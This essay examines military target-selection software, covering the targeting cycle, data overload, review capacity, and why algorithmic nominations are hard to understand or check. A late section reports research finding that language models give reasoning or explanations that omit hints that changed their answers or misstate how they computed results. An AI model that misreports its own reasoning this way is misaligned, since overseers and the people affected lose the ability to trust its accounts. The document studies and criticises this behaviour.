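# Military target-selection algorithms and the limits of human checking

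## How targets are chosen and where algorithms enter

Targeting is the process by which an armed force decides what to attack and how. The target may be a person, a vehicle, a bridge or a building. To attack it lawfully, the force must first determine what it is, whether the law and its own orders permit the attack, and how many bystanders the attack is likely to hurt. For most of the history of air power, people did this by reading reports, listening to intercepted calls and looking at photographs. Armed forces now collect far more of this material than their analysts can review, and over roughly the past decade they have turned to software that learns from data to do much of the sorting. Some of this software identifies vehicles in drone video, some scores people by their telephone records, and some proposes targets.

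The usual assurance about target-selection software is that a person still approves every target. If that person can neither read the intelligence behind a proposed target nor follow the calculation that produced it, the approval might be a substantial check or only a formality, depending on what the person is able to do when the proposal arrives.

### The targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' doctrine on targeting, describes two ways a target can reach a commander. In deliberate targeting, analysts work from a database. They study an enemy system, such as air defences or fuel supply, decide which parts of it matter most, and open an electronic folder on each candidate. A target nomination is a proposal, not yet approved, to treat a person, object or place as a target. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations,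 usually within the current 24 hours. These targets are either unexpected or already known but not on the day's list. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, the route depends on whether there is time to put the target into a plan, not on whether it is a building or a truck.

A nomination then has to pass target validation, the check that the target is what its folder describes and that the force may lawfully attack it. US doctrine divides this check into vetting and a narrower form of validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies comment on whether the analysts have characterised the target correctly. In validation, a board compares the target with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). Vetting is optional. Commanders can ask for it where the risk of mischaracterisation is high or the target may have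 a civilian use, but the Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would overstrain the agencies. The agencies' assessment does not bind the commander. So the outside check of a target's identity, the one most likely to catch a school wrongly listed as a barracks, was already in limited supply in 2018. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) drew attention to a Pentagon manual that warns, in bold type, of strategic damage from careless target development.

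Validated targets go on a standing list. The commanders of the air, land, sea and special operations forces request particular targets from it, staff rank the requests, and the overall commander approves the ranking or delegates the approval.

Execution follows six steps, which US forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Forces use these steps mostly to confirm earlier decisions when a target is planned, but the steps are nearly the whole process when it is dynamic.

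- **Find.** A sensor or an analyst detects something that might be a target. Staff pursue it at once, pass it to the deliberate planners, keep watching or drop it. They may also discover that it belongs on the no-strike list, the register of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places.
- **Fix.** Staff turn more sensors on it to settle where and what it is. The product is positive identification, which rests on characteristics that someone or something has observed, by eye or electronically. Allies differ over when this has to happen: Italy, in a reservation to the doctrine that NATO (2016) published, tied it to this step only for dynamic targeting.
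- **Track.** The sensors follow the target. If they lose it, staff have to fix it again.
- **Target.** Most of the checking and deciding happens here. Operations staff validate the target, or confirm an earlier validation, and choose a weapon. Certified specialists estimate the collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property. A military lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement but does not decide. The decision belongs to a commander with authority over the attack, and if the expected civilian harm passes a threshold it goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.
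- **Engage.** The crew receives the order and attacks, still watching for any change that ought to stop it.
- **Assess.** Analysts establish whether the weapon hit its aimpoint and what it damaged. A weapon can of course hit its aimpoint in the wrong building.

If analysts in a flying unit adjust the weapon that headquarters chose, the U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026) requires them to make sure that the commander with authority over the attack receives the change for validation before the mission.

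One aircraft with its own sensors and weapons can carry out all six steps quickly. In such cases, the Joint Chiefs expect finding and fixing to happen almost together, with much less coordination before approval. They ask for the same diligence in dynamic targeting as in deliberate targeting, but concede that staff may know less about a dynamic target when they attack it.

### Where the software enters

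Computers have long helped with this work. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend an action but leave the decision to a person, to the 1970s. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. An officer could redo that calculation on paper, but could not practically redo the work of newer systems, which extract statistical patterns from large collections of examples.

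Nadibaidze and her co-authors sort the systems by function into those that describe what is in the data, those that predict, and those that prescribe an action. This distinction helps a reviewer (any analyst, lawyer or commander who must accept or reject a nomination) because a description is much easier to check against the evidence than a prediction.

Image recognition software mostly describes what is in an image. It searches drone and satellite pictures for tanks, launchers or people, so it is used to find, fix and track targets, and again when analysts assess damage after a strike. The software draws a box around a shape, and the reviewer can look at the shape. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and led to today's Maven Smart System, started with this kind of work.

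Software that scores people works from records, so an analyst has no shape to look at. Skynet, a programme of the US National Security Agency, reportedly processed records from Pakistan's mobile phone network to find couriers for terrorist organisations, and gave a high score to anyone whose travel and contacts resembled a courier's. Israel's Lavender reportedly ranks people using phone and messaging data, social-media connections and frequent changes of address. This scoring happens at the find step, perhaps before any analyst has heard the person's name. The score is a prediction about a person's hidden role, based on millions of records. It does not necessarily determine who is targeted by itself. Nadibaidze and colleagues think Skynet was probably only one part of how the United States identified targets.

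Data fusion combines such streams. The software company Palantir sells MetaConstellation, which it says combines satellite, radar, acoustic, shipping and social-media data and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. In the Maven Smart System, also largely Palantir's work, a single display can mark potential targets with yellow boxes and no-strike zones with blue ones. Combining data this way is useful to a commander, but it can mislead anyone checking a target nomination, because two entries on the map may look like independent evidence when both come from the same intercepted call.

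At the target step, other programs match weapons to targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how this might work in *AI Decision Support Systems*. A system gives analysts a ranked list of targets with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. One target is about to move, so an analyst asks for strike options that use only the aircraft and weapons already on station. The system offers one, notes that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and revises the harm estimate. Here the system is prescribing an action, though parts of its advice are fairly easy to test because specialists know the blast radius of a bomb.

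Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can be used wherever targeting involves text, to summarise reports, draft briefings and answer questions in plain language. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the Maven Smart System reportedly includes one, Anthropic's Claude. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, warns in an article for the Modern War Institute that a general-purpose model does not capture what targeting staff mean by a word like "destroy". They mean that the target cannot perform its main function for the rest of the mission, which is more than physical damage. A fluent summary could therefore use the word in the wrong sense. Crifasi still wants the technology used in every stage of the Army's own four-part cycle (decide, detect, deliver, assess), provided that doctrine fixes the points at which a person has to step in.

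### Decision support and autonomous weapons

None of this software fires weapons, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The two can use much the same technology. Image recognition is decision support when it draws a box for an analyst, but part of an autonomous weapon when it selects a tank and steers a missile to it. Some equipment is hard to classify. Wood and colleagues describe a Ukrainian module that lets a drone complete its attack after jamming has cut the link to the operator, so the same aircraft can be under human control for most of a flight and autonomous at the end.

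Rules can treat autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differently. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that it leaves out decision-support systems on the presumption that these preserve human judgement. They think the software has often shaped the decision before a person considers it. Wood and colleagues think that software which recommends targets lets people offload the decision about who might live or die. They think many autonomous weapons raise this problem less, because a person has already set narrow limits on what the weapon may attack. Their main worry about those weapons is reliability.

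Decision support leaves someone in a position to stop the attack, which is not the case once a missile is choosing among tanks. That difference matters, but how much it matters depends on what the person in that position can do.

### Three ways to second-guess a nomination

Second-guessing a machine can mean rejecting its recommendation, checking whether its output is correct, or understanding why it produced that output. Rejecting a recommendation requires authority and perhaps courage. Checking requires evidence, and an independent check requires evidence that the system did not select or produce. Understanding requires an account of how the system got from its data to its output. A system is opaque to the people who rely on it when they cannot get such an account. A reviewer can have any one of these abilities without the others.

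In an invented case, image-recognition software finds trucks arriving at night at a cold-storage warehouse outside a town. A scoring program has given a high score to a phone that is often there in the evening. Fusion software combines the two findings and nominates the building as a probable rocket store, with 87 per cent confidence, and a language model writes a neat half-page about it.

At the find step, an analyst opens the nomination and can refuse it. She can see whether the pictures show trucks, but she cannot check the claim about rockets by reading the half-page, because the model wrote it from the same pictures and phone score. She also cannot find out why the phone scored so high. The score may be high because the phone's owner travels between towns, as both a courier and a man who delivers frozen fish would.

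The fix step gives her the best chance of an independent check. She can ask for a drone pass in daylight, look the building up in an old business register, or find out whether anyone has a source in the town. If the drone shows men unloading fish, the nomination fails, and nobody had to understand the algorithm to see it. Now suppose instead that there is no drone to spare but the system supplies an excellent explanation: the night-time deliveries raised its confidence from 60 to 87 per cent. She understands the machine and still does not know what is in the building. (The explanation is not worthless. It suggests a question, namely when cold stores usually take deliveries.)

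The people who handle the folder at the target step have the most authority and the least contact with the raw material. A specialist estimates civilian harm for a rocket store with three guards. If the place is really a business with twenty workers, the estimate can be badly wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, because it assumes the identification is right. The lawyer's advice has the same weakness unless she asks what the identification is based on and sends the folder back. In deliberate targeting there may be days or weeks for that, and the commander can ask for vetting. In dynamic targeting the trucks are already starting their engines and the staff expect to lose them in ten minutes. The commander can still refuse the strike, but there is no time to check the business register or contact the source in the town.

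During the engagement, the crew might see children in the yard and break off the attack. This checks who is present but gives little evidence of what the building is for. Assessment after the strike may show what the building was for, if someone examines the wreckage for more than the bomb's accuracy.

Even a reviewer who is able to check a machine's recommendations may trust them too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it especially where operations move fast and a system combines several analytical steps into one recommendation. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst might dismiss a reliable system's warning about real rockets simply because software produced it. Because both definitions depend on accuracy, counting approvals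 is not enough to identify either fault. A reviewer who accepts 95 of 100 nominations may be sensibly trusting a good system or blindly trusting a bad one. To tell which, someone has to find out how many of the 100 were right and whether the five refused were among the wrong ones.

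## Why there is more information than analysts can review

During the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the Pentagon bought drones with high-resolution cameras faster than it could find people to review the footage. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working round the clock could use only a fraction of it. When a roadside bomb went off, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where that person had come from. But much of their work consisted of counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Most of the sensor data disappeared before anyone had looked at it, although the Pentagon had been hiring analysts as fast as it could for years.

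### Project Maven and the unwatched video

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, founded Project Maven with a memo dated 26 April 2017, which Breaking Defense (2017) published. The team's first task was to develop software that would detect and classify objects in drone video and alert an analyst. In Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017), the project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said that analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on the mundane tasks involved in watching video. Teams of three reviewed the footage by hand, although about 60 per cent of it was of no interest because the aircraft was still flying to or from the area that mattered. Shanahan wanted software to find the stretches that contained activity and label what they showed.

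He did not think the Pentagon could solve the problem by hiring more analysts. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), reporting on a speech he gave that year, described adding 1,000 analysts as neither realistic nor feasible.

According to the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project from day to day, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Shanahan spoke of giving analysts time back, and the two aims conflict when someone has to decide how to use the time saved. Cukor also said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". Allen reports that experts had advised the department to start with a problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster, which was true of counting cars but is not true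 of proposing targets.

In 2018 Lieutenant General Charles Brown, deputy head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that his command collected enough video each year to fill 325,000 feature films. Trajectory Magazine's *USCENTCOM Seeks Data Sorting Assistance* (2018) quotes him as saying that the command had more data than it could analyse. If a film lasts two hours, the total is 650,000 hours, which 325 people could watch once in a year if each watched for 2,000 hours. Teams of three would require just under 1,000 people, and thousands already worked on drone video across the department, so the figure does not show that there was too much footage to watch. But watching footage once is a small part of analysing it, and the figure leaves out phone intercepts, satellite pictures and captured documents.

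General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told a conference in 2019 that US forces had collected a great deal of information from Islamic State on the battlefield but still found it hard to turn into something usable (Breaking Defense, 2019). In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, published during the 2026 war with Iran, he recalled "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because there was too little processing capability and too few analysts. He favours using AI in target selection for that reason. *Ontology and Cognitive Outcomes* (2020) quotes a statement by the US Director of National Intelligence that the data were growing exponentially while the workforce available to interpret them was not.

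Most of these officials were arguing for new software, and Shanahan needed Congress to approve a transfer of $70 million, so they had reason to make the problem sound large. I would not rely much on any single number, but it is hard to doubt that there is more information than analysts can review.

*Information readiness and operations*, which describes a research programme at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), says that full human analysis is no longer feasible. In Innovation Origins' *Data is indispensable for a safe society*, the programme leader Antoine de Reus says that people cannot possibly analyse everything. Neither gives a percentage. The claim, attributed to NLR, that only 3 per cent of the data is processed and 97 per cent is lost deserves no weight, because it has no source and no definition of "processed".

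More recent figures tend to measure output. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, said that computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. The figure does not measure how much more imagery arrived in the same year, or how many of the potential targets that the software found were real.

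### Why more data does not simply mean better judgement

Even if analysts could get through all the material, their judgements might not improve accordingly, partly because people miss more as they tire. Shanahan said in 2017 that analysts watched video for 6 to 11 hours at a time, doing much the same work as photographic interpreters in the Second World War (AIwire, 2017).

Working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while reasoning, also limits analysts. An analyst who opens the thirtieth report on a building cannot hold the other twenty-nine in her head. She relies on notes, a summary or an impression, any of which may have left out the detail that matters. *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* (2017) describes how overloaded people fall back on sources they know and trust, prefer information that fits what they already believe, and make more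 mistakes. This is worse than leaving a random part of the material unread, because the reports that would have changed the analyst's mind are the ones most likely to go unread. Long observation does not guarantee a correct judgment either. In 2010, a US drone crew followed a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, for hours before helicopters attacked it and killed civilians.

Some of what officials call overload is closer to a problem of poorly organized data. Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* argues that NATO has capable sensors, but that its data is scattered across national systems whose owners share it selectively. Data can also be divided within one country. According to NLR's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) voor Defensie*, the Dutch air force, army and navy each shield the data from their own platforms, which is safe but makes the data harder to combine. Katrina Manson, who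 wrote a history of Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that poor record-keeping about roadside bombs had infuriated Cukor long before the project began. He was working from analog records, and he also wanted to end the separation between intelligence staff and the people running operations.

In the invented case of the cold-storage warehouse, the most useful document was an old business register. If it is in a database that the analyst cannot search, another thousand hours of loading-bay video will not replace it.

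Analysts then have to reconcile the reports. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) treats intelligence analysis as a kind of argument, in which analysts work out which pieces of information support or contradict one another. Suppose an informant says a warehouse holds rockets, a drone shows crates of fish, and a second informant agrees with the first. The second informant's report is independent evidence only if he did not hear the claim from the first. The number of possible comparisons also grows faster than the number of reports. Five reports make 10 pairs, and 20 reports make 190. Nobody compares every pair, so analysts have to guess which conflicts matter. *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* notes that when conflicting reports come from different offices, the outcome may depend on personalities and office politics.

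The *Handbook* proposes argument mining, in which software extracts claims from text and shows how they bear on each other. That could save an analyst a good deal of reading and might alert her to an overlooked contradiction. A person still has to find out whether the first informant was lying, usually by getting evidence from another source.

### From finding targets to checking them

If software like Maven's finds in minutes what used to take a team all day, the find step of the targeting cycle is no longer the bottleneck. However, somebody must identify each additional find, compare it with other evidence and assess the potential civilian harm. These later tasks do not speed up at the same rate, partly because they can involve waiting for daylight to fly a drone over the site or for an informant in the town to reply.

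The consequences can reach well beyond targeting. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes an AI system that combined signals intelligence with public data and led US analysts to believe that a Chinese commercial ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded it. A machine may produce such a lead very quickly, but people have to establish what the ship is carrying, and doing so could cause a diplomatic crisis.

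Review capacity is the number of nominations that the available reviewers can check properly in a given time. If reviewers work through nominations separately, a backlog grows whenever:

nominations per hour > reviewers on duty ÷ hours per review

In a hypothetical force, software produces 1,000 nominations a day, and a proper check of each takes two hours. Checking them all would take 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. If the force has 20 reviewers working one shift each, they have 160 hours between them and can properly check 80 nominations, so the backlog grows by 920 a day. The daily volume is plausible. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, though planners can validate many targets long before a war.

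A commander who cannot find 230 more reviewers might let the nominations wait. The delay is tolerable for a bridge, but a truck is likely to have moved before anyone reviews it. Discarding most of the nominations leaves time to check the rest properly but may leave real rocket stores standing. The remaining option is to shorten the checks. Divided equally among 1,000 nominations a day, the reviewers' 160 hours allow 9.6 minutes for each, and at 5,000 nominations they allow 1.9 minutes. In 1.9 minutes the warehouse analyst can read only the half-page summary, while 9.6 minutes would also let her look at the pictures of the trucks and perhaps try one database.

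Real staffing is more complicated than this. Some nominations need far less than two hours because analysts have studied the site for years. Others need an analyst, a collateral-damage specialist and a lawyer in turn, so the slowest stage limits the whole process. Having 200 analysts helps little if every nomination has to pass through the same four lawyers.

Review capacity must also exceed the average load, because nominations arrive in bursts. In a standard queueing model with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews take two hours on average, the average wait is 8 hours when the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time and 38 hours at 95 per cent. Waits are shorter with a pool of reviewers, but they still lengthen sharply as the pool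 approaches full use. Cutting reviewers who seem idle on quiet days can therefore leave too few to check nominations on busy days.

### How many errors get through

Volume also affects the number of mistakes that survive review:

wrong approvals = nominations × error rate × share of errors missed

If 5 per cent of the 1,000 daily nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those errors, they stop 40 of the 50 wrong nominations and miss 10. Both percentages are hypothetical. The table shows what happens when the volume rises to 5,000 a day.

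| Nominations a day | Error rate | Wrong nominations | Share caught | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 80% | 50 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 96% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 80% | 10 |

To keep the number of wrong approvals at 10, reviewers must now catch 96 per cent of the errors, up from 80 per cent. If the force has hired no more reviewers, they must do this with a fifth of the time for each nomination. It seems more likely that they would catch a smaller share. If they caught 50 per cent, they would approve 125 wrong nominations every day. The last row shows the alternative, a system that makes a fifth as many errors per nomination. Better software could achieve this, but the force would need to measure the error rate before relying on it.

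A defender of the faster system could object that counting wrong approvals is unfair. If reviewers approve every correct nomination and still catch 80 per cent of the errors, about 1 per cent of approved targets are wrong at either volume. A force that needs to attack five times as many targets would also make five times as many mistakes by the old method, if that method could keep up. I think the objection is fair where the extra targets matter to the outcome of the war, but much weaker where the force attacks more simply because the software has found more, since there is then little military gain to set against the additional mistakes. In both cases, more mistakes harm more people in wrongly identified buildings, even if the error rate stays the same.

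The formula also does not account for some errors being easier to catch than others. A reviewer would quickly reject a nomination that mistakes a lake for an airfield. The errors that get through tend to look right, and more review time may not help much without an independent check.

### When software gives time back

Shanahan's original argument is still the best reply to all this. If analysts spend 80 per cent of their time on routine work, software that takes over some of it leaves more time for difficult cases, and the arithmetic above does not rule this out. Allen likewise wrote that automating the counting would leave plenty of higher-value analysis to do.

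Whether software that saves analysts time also improves their checking depends mainly on how the saved hours are used. For example, a hypothetical team of ten analysts has 80 working hours a day. It spends 64 on routine video work and 16 on checking nominations, enough for eight nominations at two hours each. If software halves the routine work and the team puts all 32 saved hours into checking, it has 48 hours, enough for 24 nominations at two hours each. With 12 nominations a day, each could get four hours, and the review would be better than before. With 100, each would get 29 minutes, and the review would be worse. Cukor's goal of doubling or tripling each analyst's output would push towards more nominations and less time for each, unless somebody capped the number of nominations.

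Saved time also helps only if the people who gain it can use it. An analyst who no longer counts cars can look for contrary evidence about the warehouse if she has access to the databases and can request a drone, but she cannot take over the lawyer's review of target folders.

It is fairly safe for software to skip footage of a drone's flight to its destination, because a mistake there usually means a missed target. Skipping "uninteresting" footage of a place already under suspicion is riskier, because that footage may show innocent activity, such as men unloading fish.

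Sorting nominations by difficulty could save more time. In the earlier example of 20 reviewers and 1,000 nominations a day, the software might mark 900 as easy and 100 as hard. Spending two minutes on each easy case takes 30 hours. That leaves 130 hours for the hard ones, or 78 minutes each, about eight times what an equal division would allow. If nearly all the errors are among those 100, this is a very good use of the reviewers' time. But if the sorting is no better than chance at separating out the errors, about 45 of the 50 wrong nominations are in the easy pile, where each gets two minutes.

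## Why a target-selection algorithm can be hard to understand or check

Two minutes is too little time to check a hard case, and two hours is not much better if the reviewer can see only a score. The model may have too many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for anyone to follow. A company or an army may keep the workings secret. The nomination may come from a chain of programs, each relying on the one before. The source data may be of unknown age and origin, and the software may have changed since the reviewer learned to use it. Tools that explain a model's output mainly help with the large number of parameters, and they don't fix outdated data, such as an address that was correct ten years ago but no longer is.

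Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when someone could understand it but its users lack the skill or the time. It is opaque in principle when nobody can understand it, not even its developers. Wood and Rebera think virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways.

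### A rule on one page and a network

Suppose an intelligence unit scores phones using a one-page rule written by an officer. A phone gets 3 points if it is near a watched address on four or more nights a month, 2 points if its user has changed SIM cards, and 2 points if it has exchanged calls with a known member of an armed group. It loses 2 points if it is at one workplace on most weekdays. The unit investigates any phone with 5 points or more.

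A man who delivers frozen fish at night, and has a customer in the armed group, scores 3 + 2 = 5. The analyst can do this sum in her head. An office clerk with the same night travel and the same calls would score 3, because the rule deducts 2 points for a fixed workplace. The analyst can see that a driver can never get that deduction, and she can raise the problem with the officer who wrote the rule.

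A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small calculations, using numbers that come from training examples. In a toy version with two inputs, *n* is the number of nights a month near the address and *t* is the number of towns the phone visits in a week:

*a* = max(0, *n* + *t* − 6)

*b* = max(0, *n* − *t*)

score = 2*a* − 3*b*

Here max(0, *x*) means *x*, or zero if *x* is negative. The software flags any score of 3 or more. The table gives the result for a driver who visits four towns.

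| Nights | *a* | *b* | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | No |

A fourth night visit raises the driver's score, while a fifth and a sixth lower it. Whether night visits count against him depends on how many he makes and how far he travels. The training examples may have included night watchmen, who spend many nights in one place and travel little, but nobody recorded this, and *b* has no label.

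This network is small enough to trace by hand. A network with 200 inputs and two layers of 1,000 units has about 1.2 million parameters. An analyst who worked through one parameter a second, eight hours a day, would need about 42 working days to recalculate a single phone's score. She would get the same number the computer had produced almost at once, but no explanation of it that she could discuss with a colleague.

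*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes each of a model's millions of parameters as an assumption about what the observed characteristics mean. The people who write a conventional missile-warning program choose a few such assumptions, about size, speed, altitude and trajectory. A network with fixed parameters normally gives the same score each time it receives the same input, but how it reaches that score can still be impossible to follow. Holland Michel adds that learned systems may give different outputs for the same input, which is true of language models that choose words partly at random.

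### Obstacles outside the model

Secrecy can make even the one-page rule opaque. If a company treats the point values as a trade secret, or an agency will not reveal whose calls earned the 2 points, the analyst sees only a score of 5. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed products from companies including Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, and acknowledged that they did not know exactly how each one worked inside. They expect commanders to face a similar difficulty. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a courier who learns that four nights near an address will get him flagged can stay for three. That is a reason to hide the rule from the enemy, but a force can still give its own reviewers clearances and require access to the workings in its contracts.

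Chaining components can also hide uncertainty and compound errors. At the cold-storage warehouse, the image software might have classed a shape as a truck with 70 per cent confidence. If the fusion software records only "truck", the language model's half-page will mention trucks without that uncertainty. Suppose also that three programs in a row are each right 90 per cent of the time when tested separately, their errors are unrelated, and any error spoils the result. The whole chain will then be right only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

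Holland Michel describes a chain in which one program identifies a threat, another plans a response and a third selects a weapon. An early mistake can pass through all three, with fewer people in between to stop it. He also warns that when a system merges many steps into a single output, the user can only decide whether to trust the system. Keeping the intermediate results and their uncertainty would help a reviewer more than a polished account of the final step.

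The data can be obscure even when the software is simple. If a building's database entry is marked "updated last week", someone may have checked the building then, or only corrected the spelling of its street. Stale data is at issue in the 2026 attack at Minab, in Iran. Intelligence reports contain mistakes, and opponents broadcast false radio signals. A sensor that cannot detect people through a roof gives no evidence that the building is empty. According to the ICRC report, US forces early in the Iraq war often used satellite coordinates for targets that were accurate only to within a radius of 100 metres.

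Training data raises the same questions about origin, and it may also not fit the setting where the model is used. Probasco and colleagues write that armed forces often have few examples to train on, because opponents hide their rarest and most valuable capabilities. They also warn that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. Similarly, a phone-scoring model trained on the habits of couriers in one province might be used in another, where ordinary traders have the same habits.

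Finally, the software and the war both change. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. An analyst may have learned that scores above 80 are usually right, but after an update an 80 may mean something else, and her screen may look the same. Software that isn't updated can also become less accurate as people move house, change phones or flee the fighting. Holland Michel notes that this drift can be too gradual for operators to detect before it causes harm. Systems that keep learning during use may adapt to the new conditions, but they can also acquire new biases.

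### Explanations and what the model computed

The most direct remedy for too many parameters is to use fewer. A short scoring rule or a small decision tree lets the reviewer see everything that affected the result, but it may be less accurate because it can miss patterns that a network finds. A system with enough rules also becomes complicated, and the ICRC report describes rule-based systems of the 1980s that became impossible to maintain as their developers added more. A rule can also give the wrong answer even when the reviewer understands it perfectly, as the fish driver's 5 points show.

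Other methods keep the complex model and produce an explanation of its output. The explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computed. Faithful explanations are hard to produce, and even a faithful one can describe how the model reached an incorrect nomination.

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs, but the division can mislead. In the toy network, the driver with five nights and four towns scores 3. Setting the nights to zero lowers the score to 0, so the night visits seem to have added 3 points. Shapley values, another common method, average the effect of adding each input over every possible order. Starting from no nights and no towns, adding the nights first takes the score from 0 to −15, and adding the towns then raises it by 18. In the opposite order, the towns add nothing and the nights add 3. The averages are −6 for the nights and +9 for the towns.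 The night visits therefore count against the driver under the first method but in his favour under Shapley values. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a bar chart on a targeting screen is unlikely to show which method was used.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the result. This driver would have been cleared with either three nights or six. An analyst shown only one of these would get a misleading idea of the rule. She could not learn from either one whether he is a courier.

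For images, a heat map colours the areas that most influenced the output. If it colours the snow around a tank rather than the tank, the network may have learned to recognise winter photographs. Colour on the gun barrel is more reassuring but less informative, because the network may be responding to any long, thin shape. Developers can test the map by scrambling the network's parameters and drawing it again. If the map hardly changes, it probably shows the edges in the picture and has little to do with what the network had learned.

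Confidence scores, which seem the easiest explanation to use, are ideally calibrated so that 87 per cent of the nominations marked 87 per cent are right. That describes a group of nominations under test conditions. Holland Michel explains that the score reflects how well a case matches earlier patterns, which is an imperfect guide to whether the claim is true this time. To show how small differences in data collection can cause errors, he cites a US Air Force targeting system with a supposed success rate of 90 per cent and a real one nearer 25 per cent.

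Probasco and colleagues suggest wording forecasts more honestly. A system could report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators, instead of giving a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. Similarly, the phone score could come with the number of phones with that score that someone later investigated, and how many of those belonged to members. The reviewer should also know if nobody has investigated any.

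Language models can give reasons in fluent prose, but the evidence on whether stated reasons match the real ones is worst for these models. Probasco and her co-authors cited 2023 research in which models invented justifications that suited users' expectations. Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can also omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

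*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces the calculations inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Developers have since replaced these models, and neither experiment concerned targets, so the percentages may not hold for the software that armed forces use now. But a language model generates its explanation in much the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees a match with the calculation that produced the answer. A written reason for a nomination therefore needs the same checking as the nomination. (How explanations change people's willingness to accept advice is a separate matter, which experimenters have also studied.)

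Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, thinks explanation methods are useful mainly to designers and people investigating faults. He worries that explanations could become a formality that makes users feel a system is safe to rely on. The toy network gives his view some support. A designer who saw the night-watchman effect could retrain the model, but a reviewer with ten minutes to check one nomination could not. She might still learn from an explanation that the result depended on night visits, and then find out what the man does at night.

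### Checking the target without understanding the model

If she can find that out, she may not need to understand the model. Wood argues that predictability is enough for many simple autonomous weapons, because their users need to know when the equipment works and when it fails but do not have to be engineers. Wood and Rebera extend the argument to opaque systems with a case much like the drone pass over the warehouse. A system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, but the operator looks at the video, sees no weapon, and does not act on the error.

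When a system draws a box around a tank at the edge of a wood, an analyst can check the label by looking for a turret, a gun and tracks. It hardly matters that she can't interpret the system's million parameters. But her check isn't independent, because the system chose the picture. The tank may be a decoy or a wreck, or it may have left since the picture was taken. A new drone pass would show whether it is still there, and a thermal image might show whether its engine has been running. People can also misidentify what they see. The ICRC report describes a December 2008 air strike in Gaza on civilians whose oxygen tanks the decision-makers had mistaken for rockets. Even so, the system's claim is about a physical object, which an analyst can check with another sensor.

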